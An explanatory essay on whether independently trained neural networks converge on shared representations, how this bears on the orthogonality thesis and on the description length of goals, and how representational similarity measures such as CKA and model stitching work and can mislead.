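# Do independently trained neural networks learn the same concepts, and does that make goals short to state?

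## What is claimed to converge, and why it bears on goals

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error between the network's output and the data. Nobody prescribes what the network should compute between its input and its output, so two networks trained separately could give the same answers while representing their inputs quite differently. In practice, their internal representations are often similar. Some researchers hold that these representations grow more similar as networks become more capable, a tendency called representational convergence.

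The tendency bears on an older question in the philosophy of AI, which is whether a highly intelligent system could have any goal or only some goals. If capable learners of every sort form the same concepts, a goal stated in those concepts might be easy to express inside any of them, even if no human has that goal. Whether this follows depends on exactly what converges, and researchers have made several different claims about that.

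### Representations and features

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and for a given input each neuron takes a numerical value, its activation. The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function *f*: *X* → ℝⁿ, which assigns a list of *n* numbers to every input in some domain *X*. In a modern network, *n* is many thousands.

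Within one network, similar inputs tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. In a language model, for example, the vector for "dog" lies near those for "pet" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses" (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). Vectors from two networks can't be compared directly, because the seventeenth neuron of one has no particular relation to the seventeenth neuron of the other. Researchers instead compare the patterns of similarity within each network, checking, for example, whether "dog" lies closer to "cat" than to "wolf" in both.

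A feature is a single property of the input that the network encodes. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define it as a scalar function of the input, which gives one number per input, and hold that features correspond to directions in a layer's activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, or in the simplest case a single neuron. They mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its early layers contain neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each tuned to its own orientation, and a later layer has a neuron that responds to dogs' heads at any angle. A neuron doesn't always correspond to a single feature, though. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Two networks could therefore share a feature without having any neuron in common.

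"Concept" is a looser word. In this debate it usually means a variable that stands for a kind of thing or quantity in the world, such as dogs or temperature, and that a learner can use across many inputs and predictions. A curve detector is a feature, but few people would call it a concept in that sense.

### What "independently trained" can mean

Independently trained networks always have something in common. Some differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples, while others differ even in the kind of data they receive. The more they have in common, the more ways there are to explain a resemblance between them without assuming that it reflects the world.

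| What differs | What the networks may still share | What a resemblance would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Architecture, objective, data | An accident of the starting point |
| Architecture (the layout of layers and connections) | Objective, data | A quirk of one design |
| Objective (the score that training improves) | Data | A by-product of one task |
| Data | Modality, and often the habits of the people who collected the data | A quirk of one dataset |
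| Modality (text, images, sound) | The world that the data describe, and human choices about what to record | A peculiarity of one kind of signal |

The table assumes that differences accumulate, so networks in a lower row may also differ in the ways listed above it. Data ranks above architecture and objective because, as Quanta Magazine points out, stronger networks trained on the same data may come to agree simply by getting better at picking up that dataset's quirks. Agreement across datasets makes this less likely, and agreement between a network trained only on images and one trained only on text makes it less likely still. Even then, the two networks are not fully independent, since people took the photographs and wrote the text.

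### Three hypotheses, from weaker to stronger

The universality hypothesis is the most modest of the three. Olah and colleagues state it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them, such as the weights that combine features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue into one for a dog's head. The hypothesis concerns only these parts, so two networks might share many features and differ in everything else. It also requires more than correlation between parts. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs but still be different features. Olah and colleagues offered the hypothesis as speculation and called their own evidence anecdotal. It consisted of a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, that recurred in image networks of different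 designs. They wrote that if the hypothesis held in its strongest form, one could imagine a kind of periodic table of visual features. They left open whether the low-level cases were typical or exceptional.

Huh and colleagues propose the platonic representation hypothesis, which says that the whole representations of networks with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They treat a photograph *X* and a caption *Y* as projections of the same underlying world *Z*, much as the shadows in Plato's cave are projections of objects the prisoners cannot see. In this picture, a network has to capture more about *Z* as it models more photographs or more captions, so networks trained on either end up alike. Other researchers had already described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all well-performing networks represent the world in the same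 way. Huh and colleagues add that this common representation reflects the statistics of the events that produced the data. They support this claim with an experiment on vision and language models, but concede that convergence is limited because modalities can carry different information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the most far-reaching claim, because it covers learners in general (humans, neural networks, perhaps aliens) and specifies what they share. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits it into three sub-claims, which can be true or false separately.

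Abstractability is the claim that the world can be summarized briefly, because for most systems the information that matters far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. Wentworth's example is a box of balls that bounce around without losing energy. Chaos soon destroys any usable knowledge of each ball's position and speed, and what an observer can still predict depends on the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Similarly, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting what the gearbox will do requires only the gear's angle of rotation.

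Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, such as trees, cars and other people. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical and hopes to establish much of convergence by proving theorems. He and David Lorell have since proved one in *Natural Latents* (2025), which gives conditions under which one learner's hidden variable must be a function of another's.

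*Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's programme by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, distinguishes several things that convergence might mean. (It calls the whole family "the Universality Hypothesis", a much broader use of the term than Olah's.) One is that different systems each learn some subset of a common stock of abstractions. Another is that this stock is roughly discrete. For example, a gear has a rotational velocity ω and a temperature *T*, and a learner might track either. If learners instead tracked arbitrary mixtures *a*ω + *bT*, with *a* and *b* varying smoothly from one learner to the next, they would have no definite abstraction in common. A third is that any general learner could acquire the whole stock, as someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but picks it up after a few encounters.

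It is also an open question how unique the shared set of concepts must be. McDougall (2021), in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, borrows John Maxwell's distinction between two versions of the hypothesis. In the "unique" version, there is one definitive abstraction for humans and AIs to converge on. In the "useful" version, there are finitely many good abstractions, and an AI that learns a wide enough range of them will probably learn the ones humans use.

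The claims are ranked in strength by how much they cover, but the stronger ones do not strictly entail the weaker ones. Two learners could both have the concept of a tree but arrange trees, shrubs and ferns so differently that their representations differ overall. Two others could have very similar representations overall without either having a cleanly separable concept.

### Description length

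The description length of a thing is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given language. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one item out of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, picking one out of *N* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *N* bits.

The length of a goal's description depends on the language used. A shelfmark of a dozen characters identifies a book for anyone who has the right library, but someone without the library needs the full text. For a learner, the library is whatever its model of the world already contains. *L*(*g*) is the length of a goal *g* described from scratch, and *L*(*g* | *M*) is its length relative to a model *M*. *L*(*g* | *M*) can be very small even when *L*(*g*) is very large.

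Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples. A handful of examples carries very little information, so babies must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. The word's meaning is therefore short to state relative to what the baby already knows.

### The orthogonality thesis and the worry about simplicity

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put forward the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent machine might want nothing except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very dim system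 may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, so it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing.

Armstrong (2013) defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence* that explicitly considers the length of a goal. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal does not refer to the agent's own intelligence and is "of feasible complexity". An agent could not function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if checking the goal took twenty years each time.

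For systems that learn, a goal's length may matter long before its description would fill five planets. Whatever final goals a neural network has come from training rather than from engineers writing them in, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Are Converging on the Human Perception of Reality* lists this bias among the reasons Huh and colleagues expect convergence. If many different goals fit the training data equally well, a learner with this bias would tend to end up with one that is short relative to its model, and goals with long descriptions would hardly ever arise. The orthogonality thesis could then be true of possible agents but a poor guide to the ones that training produces.

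A network trained on human text might have short descriptions for what humans care about and need long ones for anything else. If so, a preference for simplicity would steer it towards goals resembling human ones. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks it would be easier to build an AI that maximises paperclips than one with human-like values, because the paperclip goal is simpler. His reasoning assumes that "paperclip" already has a short description.

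### The reply: "maximise the amount of diamond"

Diamond is a clearer example than paperclips. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that creates as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it can be defined physically. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

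Turning the universe into diamond is an inhuman final goal, since hardly anyone wants it, but the concept of diamond seems to owe little to human beings. Diamond is hard, stable and transparent wherever it occurs, so a learner that has to predict what scratches glass or bends light would benefit from representing it, even if it never reads a human sentence. Stating the goal in terms of raw sensor readings takes a very long description, which must first explain atoms and bonds. Relative to a model that already contains the concept of diamond, the goal is little more than a pointer to that concept and an instruction to increase the amount. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the goal is similarly short relative to any capable learner's model, because the shared concept comes from physics rather than from human origin.

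Set out in full, the argument has four steps.

1. Learners converge. Separately trained learners form increasingly similar representations of the same things as they become more capable.
2. What they share are concepts. The similarity includes separate, usable variables such as the amount of diamond, and goes beyond a broad resemblance in how inputs group together.
3. The concepts are available to any learner. A capable system forms them, or can form them, because of how the world is, even if it has a non-human design and no human data.
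4. A goal built from them is therefore short. For any such learner *M*, the relative length *L*(*g* | *M*) is small, whether or not *g* resembles anything a human wants.

The platonic representation hypothesis, if true, would establish step 1 for neural networks. Steps 2 and 3 rely on abstractability and convergence, including the idea that the shared set of abstractions is discrete. Step 4 follows from counting bits. The argument depends little on human-compatibility, which lets people state the goal in their own words. A goal over natural abstractions would be just as short for a learner if no human had ever thought of those abstractions.

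If the argument succeeds, a bias towards simplicity does not confine learners to human-like goals, and any of them could acquire the goal "maximise the amount of diamond". Only goals over natural abstractions become shorter to state. A goal of maximising *a*ω + *bT* across all the gears in the world, with *a* and *b* specified to a million decimal places, would remain about as long as before.

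## How the similarity of two representations is measured

Step 1 of the argument is that capable learners come to represent the same things in increasingly similar ways. Testing this requires a numerical measure of how similar two representations are. Researchers have proposed dozens, and their results conflict often enough that whether two networks count as alike can depend on which measure is used.

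### Why raw activations don't match up

Suppose researchers show the same *n* inputs to two networks and record one layer of each. The results form two tables, *A* and *B*, with a row for each input and a column for each of the layer's *d* neurons (*d* is the layer's width). The order of the columns is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons, along with the weights into and out of them, doesn't change what the network computes. Much larger changes can also leave the output the same. Multiplying every row of *A* by an invertible matrix *W* may rotate, stretch and shear the space of activations, but multiplying the next layer's weights by *W*⁻¹ undoes this.

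Every measure of similarity involves a choice about which differences to ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six kinds of change that measures commonly ignore: reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the space, scaling all activations by one factor, applying any invertible linear map, shifting every vector by the same amount, and combining a linear map with a shift. The more changes a measure ignores, the fewer representations it can distinguish. The right choice depends on the case. For example, rotation matters if each axis has its own meaning, as in word vectors built so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark".

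In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed that a similarity measure should ignore only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, which leave the relative distances between inputs unchanged. One reason to ignore all invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo them. But they proved that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a measure that does so gives the same score to every representation of full rank, because an invertible map can then turn any of these representations into any other. They also argued that scale carries information, since training tends to fit the directions of greatest variance first and networks trained from different seeds have similar high-variance directions.

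### The main measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of *A*'s neurons and the weighted sum of *B*'s neurons that correlate most strongly across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. Repeating the search among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones gives ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on, up to the width *d* of the narrower layer. The usual score is the mean:

CCA(*A*, *B*) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_*d*) / *d*

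CCA counts every direction equally, even one along which the activations barely vary and which may be mostly noise. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards such directions before applying CCA. It keeps only enough principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to account for a set share of each layer's variance, usually 99%. Projection-weighted CCA keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to those whose directions account for more of the original activations.

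Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares two networks without matching their neurons. For each network, it computes how dissimilar the representations of every pair of inputs are, which gives a list of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 numbers for *n* inputs. The score is the correlation between the two lists, often a rank correlation. Because the lists refer to pairs of inputs, researchers can also use RSA to compare a network with recordings from a brain.

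Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, also works with pairs of inputs. In its standard linear version, the similarity of two inputs is their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching activations. After subtracting each column's mean, the formula is

CKA(*A*, *B*) = ‖*A*ᵀ*B*‖² / (‖*A*ᵀ*A*‖ ‖*B*ᵀ*B*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their inner product in *A* times their inner product in *B*. It is large when the same pairs are similar in both networks. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

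The Procrustes distance is how far apart two sets of points remain after the best possible rotation or reflection *Q*:

*D*(*A*, *B*) = min over *Q* of ‖*AQ* − *B*‖

A Procrustes distance of zero is a perfect match. If both tables are centred and scaled to norm 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2Σ*sᵢ*, where the *sᵢ* are the singular values of *A*ᵀ*B*, the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main axes. The numerator of CKA is instead Σ*sᵢ*², a difference that *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out. Squaring shrinks small values more than large ones, so CKA depends more heavily than the Procrustes distance on the few strongest shared directions. The paper also proves that a CKA close to 1 guarantees a small Procrustes distance after rescaling.

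The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the identity of each input's neighbours. If *N_A*(*i*) is the set of the *k* inputs closest to input *i* in *A*, and *N_B*(*i*) is the same for *B*, then

mutual nearest-neighbour score = (1/*nk*) Σ*ᵢ* |*N_A*(*i*) ∩ *N_B*(*i*)|

Huh and colleagues used this score in their paper on the platonic representation hypothesis. They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality, and they considered it too strict for their purpose. That reason is defensible, but the best-known evidence for convergence still comes from a measure they chose after another reasonable one had shown little.

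| Measure | What it compares | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Best-correlated weighted sums of neurons | Any invertible linear map; shifts |
| SVCCA | The same, within high-variance directions | Rotations and reflections; uniform scaling; shifts |
| RSA | Lists of pairwise dissimilarities | Depends on the dissimilarity used; with ordinary distances and rank correlation, the same as SVCCA |
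| Linear CKA | Pairwise inner products | Rotations and reflections; uniform scaling; shifts |
| Procrustes distance | Positions after the best rotation | Rotations and reflections; also shifts and uniform scaling if both tables are normalised first |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest | Rotations and reflections; uniform scaling; any distortion that keeps every input's neighbours |

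Reordering the neurons is a special case of rotation and reflection, so none of these scores depends on how the neurons are numbered.

### A worked example

Imagine two networks whose layers have a single neuron each, with these activations for six words:

| | dog | wolf | rose | tulip | car | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network *A* | −11 | −9 | −1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Network *B* | −1 | 1 | −11 | −9 | 9 | 11 |

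All six items have the same nearest neighbour in both networks. For example, the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "wolf", and that of "rose" is "tulip". With *k* = 1, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is therefore 6/6 = 1.

Each row already has a mean of zero, so CKA needs no further centring. *A*ᵀ*B* is the single number 11 − 9 + 11 − 9 + 81 + 121 = 206, and *A*ᵀ*A* and *B*ᵀ*B* are both 406. CKA is therefore 206² / (406 × 406), or about 0.26.

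The measures disagree because the networks pair the words identically but arrange the pairs differently. "Dog" is 20 away from "car" in *A* and 10 away in *B*, while "rose" is 10 away from "car" in *A* and 20 away in *B*. With *k* = 1, the nearest-neighbour score depends only on which word is closest, so these longer distances don't affect it. CKA uses every pair of inputs, and inputs far from the centre count most. "Car" and "lorry" alone contribute 202 of the 206. If *k* rises to 2, the nearest-neighbour score falls to 0.5, because every word's second-nearest neighbour differs between the networks.

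The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose that network *A* assigns −24, −21 and −15 to "dog", "wolf" and "cat", and 16, 19 and 25 to "car", "lorry" and "bus". Network *B* uses the same numbers but swaps the values of "wolf" and "cat", and those of "lorry" and "bus". No word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the score with *k* = 1 is 0, but CKA is 0.94. The networks share coarse structure, the separation of animals from vehicles, but differ in fine structure, the order of the items within each category.

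### Chance baselines

Neither measure averages zero when two representations are unrelated. The expected nearest-neighbour score is then *k*/(*n* − 1), because each of an input's *k* neighbours in *A* has that chance of also being among its *k* neighbours in *B*. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024 this is about 0.0098, so a score of 0.1, which looks poor, is about ten times what chance would give. In the example with six words and *k* = 1, chance gives 0.2. The score also depends on *k* and *n* when the representations are related. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that any two networks score 1 if *k* covers all the other inputs, and finds that one reported trend towards convergence weakens as *n* grows.

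The CKA score that two unrelated layers get by chance depends on their widths and the number of inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for independent random activations with equal variance in every direction, the expected squared size of the covariance between the two layers is *d_A* *d_B*/(*n* − 1), where *d_A* and *d_B* are the widths and *n* is the number of inputs. After dividing by the terms in CKA's denominator, two such layers of equal width *d* score roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5 for layers of 1,024 neurons and about 0.8 for layers of 4,096. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along a few directions. But larger networks are usually wider, so their CKA scores can rise with size even if the networks have nothing more in common.

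A standard correction leaves out each input's inner product with itself. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) gives it in explicit form. The squared norm ‖*A*ᵀ*B*‖² becomes

‖*A*ᵀ*B*‖² − *nR*/(*n* − 2) + *T_A* *T_B*/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2))

where *T_A* and *T_B* are the sums of the squared lengths of the rows of *A* and *B*, and *R* is the sum over inputs of the product of the two squared lengths. The same replacement applies to the terms in the denominator. Corrected scores for unrelated layers lie around zero and can be negative.

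Depth causes a separate problem because researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try all pairs and report the best score. A network with 30 layers and one with 40 have 1,200 pairs of layers between them, and the highest of 1,200 chance scores is well above the average. Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together. They shuffle the rows of one table many times, repeat the whole calculation each time (including the search for the best pair), and compare the real score with the shuffled scores. They have used this method to re-examine the evidence from vision and language models.

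### Testing the measures

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check for similarity measures. If two networks have the same design and differ only in their random seed, each layer of one should be most similar to the corresponding layer of the other. They trained ten image classifiers of ten layers each and counted how often each measure correctly matched layers. Linear CKA was correct 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, SVCCA between 10% and 15% depending on how they averaged the correlations, and plain CCA at most 10.6%. In Transformers, the design behind most language models, all the measures did reasonably well.

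This result did much to make CKA the standard measure, but the check tests only whether a measure finds the right layer. Kornblith and colleagues also found that what the networks shared lay mostly along the directions of greatest variance. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, about as many as there were categories in the training data. A high CKA between such layers could therefore reflect little more than the labels the networks were trained on.

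*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested whether the measures respond to the changes that matter and only those. The researchers took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. To see how much useful information remained, they trained a simple classifier on the activations to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They also recorded how many components they had to delete before each measure found a bigger difference between the original and reduced layers than between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

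| Measure | Share of components deleted before the difference stood out | Classifier accuracy at that point (80% before deletion, 50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By this test, CKA does not detect the loss of most of what the classifier was using. Projection-weighted CCA is more sensitive, but the random seed also affects it strongly. By this measure, the seventh layers of two BERT models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. Ding and colleagues found the Procrustes distance the most consistent across a wider set of comparisons. No measure reliably predicted how networks trained from scratch with different seeds would differ on unfamiliar inputs.

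Those studies tested only a handful of measures. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items). Two of its six tests check whether similarity scores track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four check whether the scores separate networks trained in different ways, or layers at different depths. No measure did best in every case. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. The best measure for vision models closely resembles the mutual nearest-neighbour score, but divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined.

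In one of these tests, Klabunde and colleagues checked whether each measure could separate networks that use different features. They planted artificial clues to the right answer in the training data and varied how reliable the clues were, so that different groups of networks learned to rely on them to different degrees. CKA separated the groups perfectly for one image classifier, scoring 1.00, but scored 0.38 for BERT on film reviews, where no measure scored above 0.64. The benchmark covers only the last hidden layers of classifiers, but it suggests that networks using different features can be hard to tell apart by similarity scores, at least for text.

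### What a high score licenses

A score well above its chance baseline shows that two networks agree on the relations the measure uses, for the inputs tested. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that a rise in one score need not mean that the representations are converging in every respect. As in the example with six words, two networks can come to agree on which inputs are near each other while the larger distances between inputs still differ from one network to the other.

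Two networks can also behave differently despite a high score. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that two representations with exactly the same information about the input can support every task equally well. But a CKA of 0.95 is short of an exact match, and the deletions in BERT show that a network can lose a lot of useful information before CKA changes noticeably. Networks that behave alike can also have different representations, since they can solve a task while discarding different details that the task doesn't need.

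A low score is also weak evidence that two networks have different concepts. Suppose two networks, with representations *A* and *B*, each have one neuron for size and one for colour, and the two properties are uncorrelated. In *A*, the activations for size spread ten times as widely as those for colour, and in *B*, those for colour spread ten times as widely as those for size. Rescaling the two neurons turns either representation into the other, but their CKA is only 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* constructs pairs of this kind whose CKA approaches zero even though a linear map fits them perfectly. Whether such networks count as similar depends on which transformations the comparison allows, as Almudévar and Ortega argue.

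Step 2 of the argument requires networks to share separate, usable concepts such as diamond. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) points out that similarity scores don't identify which features two networks share. Two networks could have a CKA close to 1 even if only one of them represents diamond, provided that diamond corresponds to a direction of low variance.

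## Joining half of one network to half of another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation, which a similarity score doesn't show. Researchers build a hybrid from network *A* up to a chosen layer and network *B* after it, freeze the weights of both halves, and train only a small map between them. They compare the hybrid's accuracy with that of *B* alone.

### The procedure

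Let *a*(*x*) be *A*'s activations at the chosen layer for an input *x*, let *b*(*x*) be *B*'s activations at its own chosen layer, and let *h* be the function that *B*'s remaining layers compute. *B* on its own outputs *h*(*b*(*x*)). The hybrid outputs *h*(*T*(*a*(*x*))), where *T* is the trained map. In the usual procedure, training adjusts *T* to reduce the hybrid's errors on labelled examples. The stitching penalty is the extra error on new examples:

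penalty = error of *h*(*T*(*a*(*x*))) − error of *h*(*b*(*x*))

*A* is the sender and *B* the receiver. A penalty near zero means that *A*'s early layers can replace *B*'s with almost no loss in performance, and a negative penalty means that they work better than *B*'s own.

*T* has to be weak, because a powerful map could learn the task by itself and succeed whatever *A* contained. Researchers usually restrict it to an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In an image network they apply the same map at every position, so *T* can mix features but can't move them around the picture. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, checked that this was restrictive enough by using an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially when the untrained part included many layers.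 Retraining all of *B*'s later layers instead gave enough freedom that an untrained sender could do as well as a trained one.

Stitching has some practical advantages over CKA. Adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but *T* can give those columns zero weight. The stitching penalty is also easier to interpret because it is a loss of accuracy, whereas the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 has no clear meaning.

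### Early results

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. They found that certain early layers of a network trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, were compatible with AlexNet, an object classifier. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones, which fits the common view that early layers compute general-purpose features and late ones specialise in the network's task.

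Bansal and colleagues used the method to test whether networks share representations (the "Anna Karenina" scenario) or have incompatible ones even when they perform equally well (the "snowflakes" scenario). For each of six designs, they trained two networks from different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They could stitch the two together at any layer, and accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) also joined image networks with different starting weights, in many cases without a significant loss.

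Bansal and colleagues made a more demanding comparison using self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. They added a simple classifier to each of several such networks and stitched them to a network trained entirely with labels. All had the same design and had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Stitching lowered accuracy by at most about five points. For a smaller pair trained on CIFAR-10, the drop never exceeded three points, although CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

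The early layers of better networks also improved weaker networks. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000. The network with more data could instead have learned features that the weaker network's later layers couldn't use. Even a network trained only to separate animals from objects had early layers about as good as those of a network trained on all ten categories.

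### Relative representations

Moschella and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, removed the need for a trained map. They chose a fixed set of anchor items, the same for both networks, and described every other item by its similarity to each anchor. If *v*(*x*) is a network's vector for item *x* and *q*₁, …, *q_m* are the anchors, the relative representation is

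*r*(*x*) = (cos(*v*(*x*), *v*(*q*₁)), …, cos(*v*(*x*), *v*(*q_m*)))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose one network places two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an item at (0.6, 0.8). The item's relative representation is then (0.6, 0.8). A second network has the same arrangement turned through 90 degrees, with the anchors at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the item at (−0.8, 0.6). The relative representation is still (0.6, 0.8), so later layers trained on relative representations from the first network can accept those from the second without further training.

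The method works only if the angles between items match in the two networks. Doubling the first coordinate of everything in the first arrangement would change the item's relative representation to (0.83, 0.55). An affine map could undo that stretch, so success with relative representations is evidence of a closer match than success with an ordinary stitch.

### Why a successful stitch can mislead

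In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that stitching often succeeds between layers that do very different work, which it shouldn't if it measures similarity. They trained 16 small image networks on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs at every combination of layers. Even when activations from near the end of one network were fed into another near its start, the combined network could still classify images accurately. Stitching mostly failed when the networks had random weights, so the earlier successes weren't simply due to the map being too powerful. They suggested that late layers might retain more detail than people assume, or that the map might produce unusual activations that happen to give the right label, but their measurements didn't settle the question.

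In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained detectors to recognise activations that a layer would not normally produce. The detectors flagged most of the stitched activations, even in hybrids with excellent accuracy. Stitching also failed a very basic check, which is that each layer in a network should be most similar to itself. It picked the right layer only 64% of the time in ResNet-18, a standard image network, and 24% in a small Vision Transformer.

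Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that a stitch can succeed even when the sender has no information about the receiver's task. They trained one network to recognise ten plain colours and another to classify greyscale handwritten digits, which it did with 99.0% accuracy. They then assigned each colour to a digit, such as red to 0, and trained and tested the map on patches of colour that contained no digits. The hybrid scored 100% at every layer they tried.

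They also replaced the sender with clustered noise, made by choosing a random vector for each class and scattering points around it. In a third test, they fed the activations of a network trained on ImageNet into a network trained to recognise birds by their songs.

| Sender | Receiver | Accuracy of the hybrid | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only network | Digit classifier | 100% at every layer | 99.0% |
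| Clustered noise | ImageNet classifier | 4–5% at the two earliest points, 97–100% later | 76.1% |
| ImageNet network, ten categories | Bird-song classifier | 15% at the earliest point, 88% just before the final layer | 78.0% |

These hybrids can work because the receiver's later layers give the right label whenever a class's activations land in the right region. Suppose the sender's activations form ten tight clusters with centres μ₁, …, μ₁₀, and the receiver's clusters have centres ν₁, …, ν₁₀. An affine map with *T*(μ*ᵢ*) = ν*ᵢ* for every *i* exists as long as no μ*ᵢ* is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. Ten centres in a space of several hundred dimensions almost always meet this condition. The receiver then gives the right labels, whether the clusters came from shapes, colours or random numbers. Smith and colleagues favour this explanation and found that accuracy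 fell as they scattered the noise more widely around each centre.

These tests depart from the usual procedure, in which the map learns from data for the receiver's own task, so one could object to them. But Smith and colleagues also used images that could be classified correctly by either the digit or the background colour. A network that had learned to classify by colour still counted as compatible with one that had learned to classify by shape.

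Bansal and colleagues' results are therefore weaker evidence of shared features than they appear, particularly for late layers, where any good classifier groups images by class. Grouping by class explains less about early layers, but an affine map can sometimes undo what even a random network has done in those layers, as Hernandez and colleagues noted. The low penalties show that the networks are compatible for the task, but not that supervised and self-supervised networks detect the same properties of an image.

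### Stricter tests

Direct matching trains *T* without labels by making *T*(*a*(*x*)) as close as possible to *b*(*x*), the receiver's own activations for the same input. For an affine map, this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. With direct matching, every layer in Balogh and Jelasity's networks was most similar to itself. Between ResNet-18 networks trained from different seeds, the distance left after matching identified the corresponding layer 92.5% of the time, close to CKA's 96.1%. Both did much worse on Vision Transformers, where direct matching scored 25% and CKA 35%.

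Direct matching doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a network on photographs with added pixels whose colour revealed the category. The network did barely better than chance on ordinary photographs. But on photographs with the added pixels, its deep layers appeared highly compatible with an ordinary classifier, even under direct matching.

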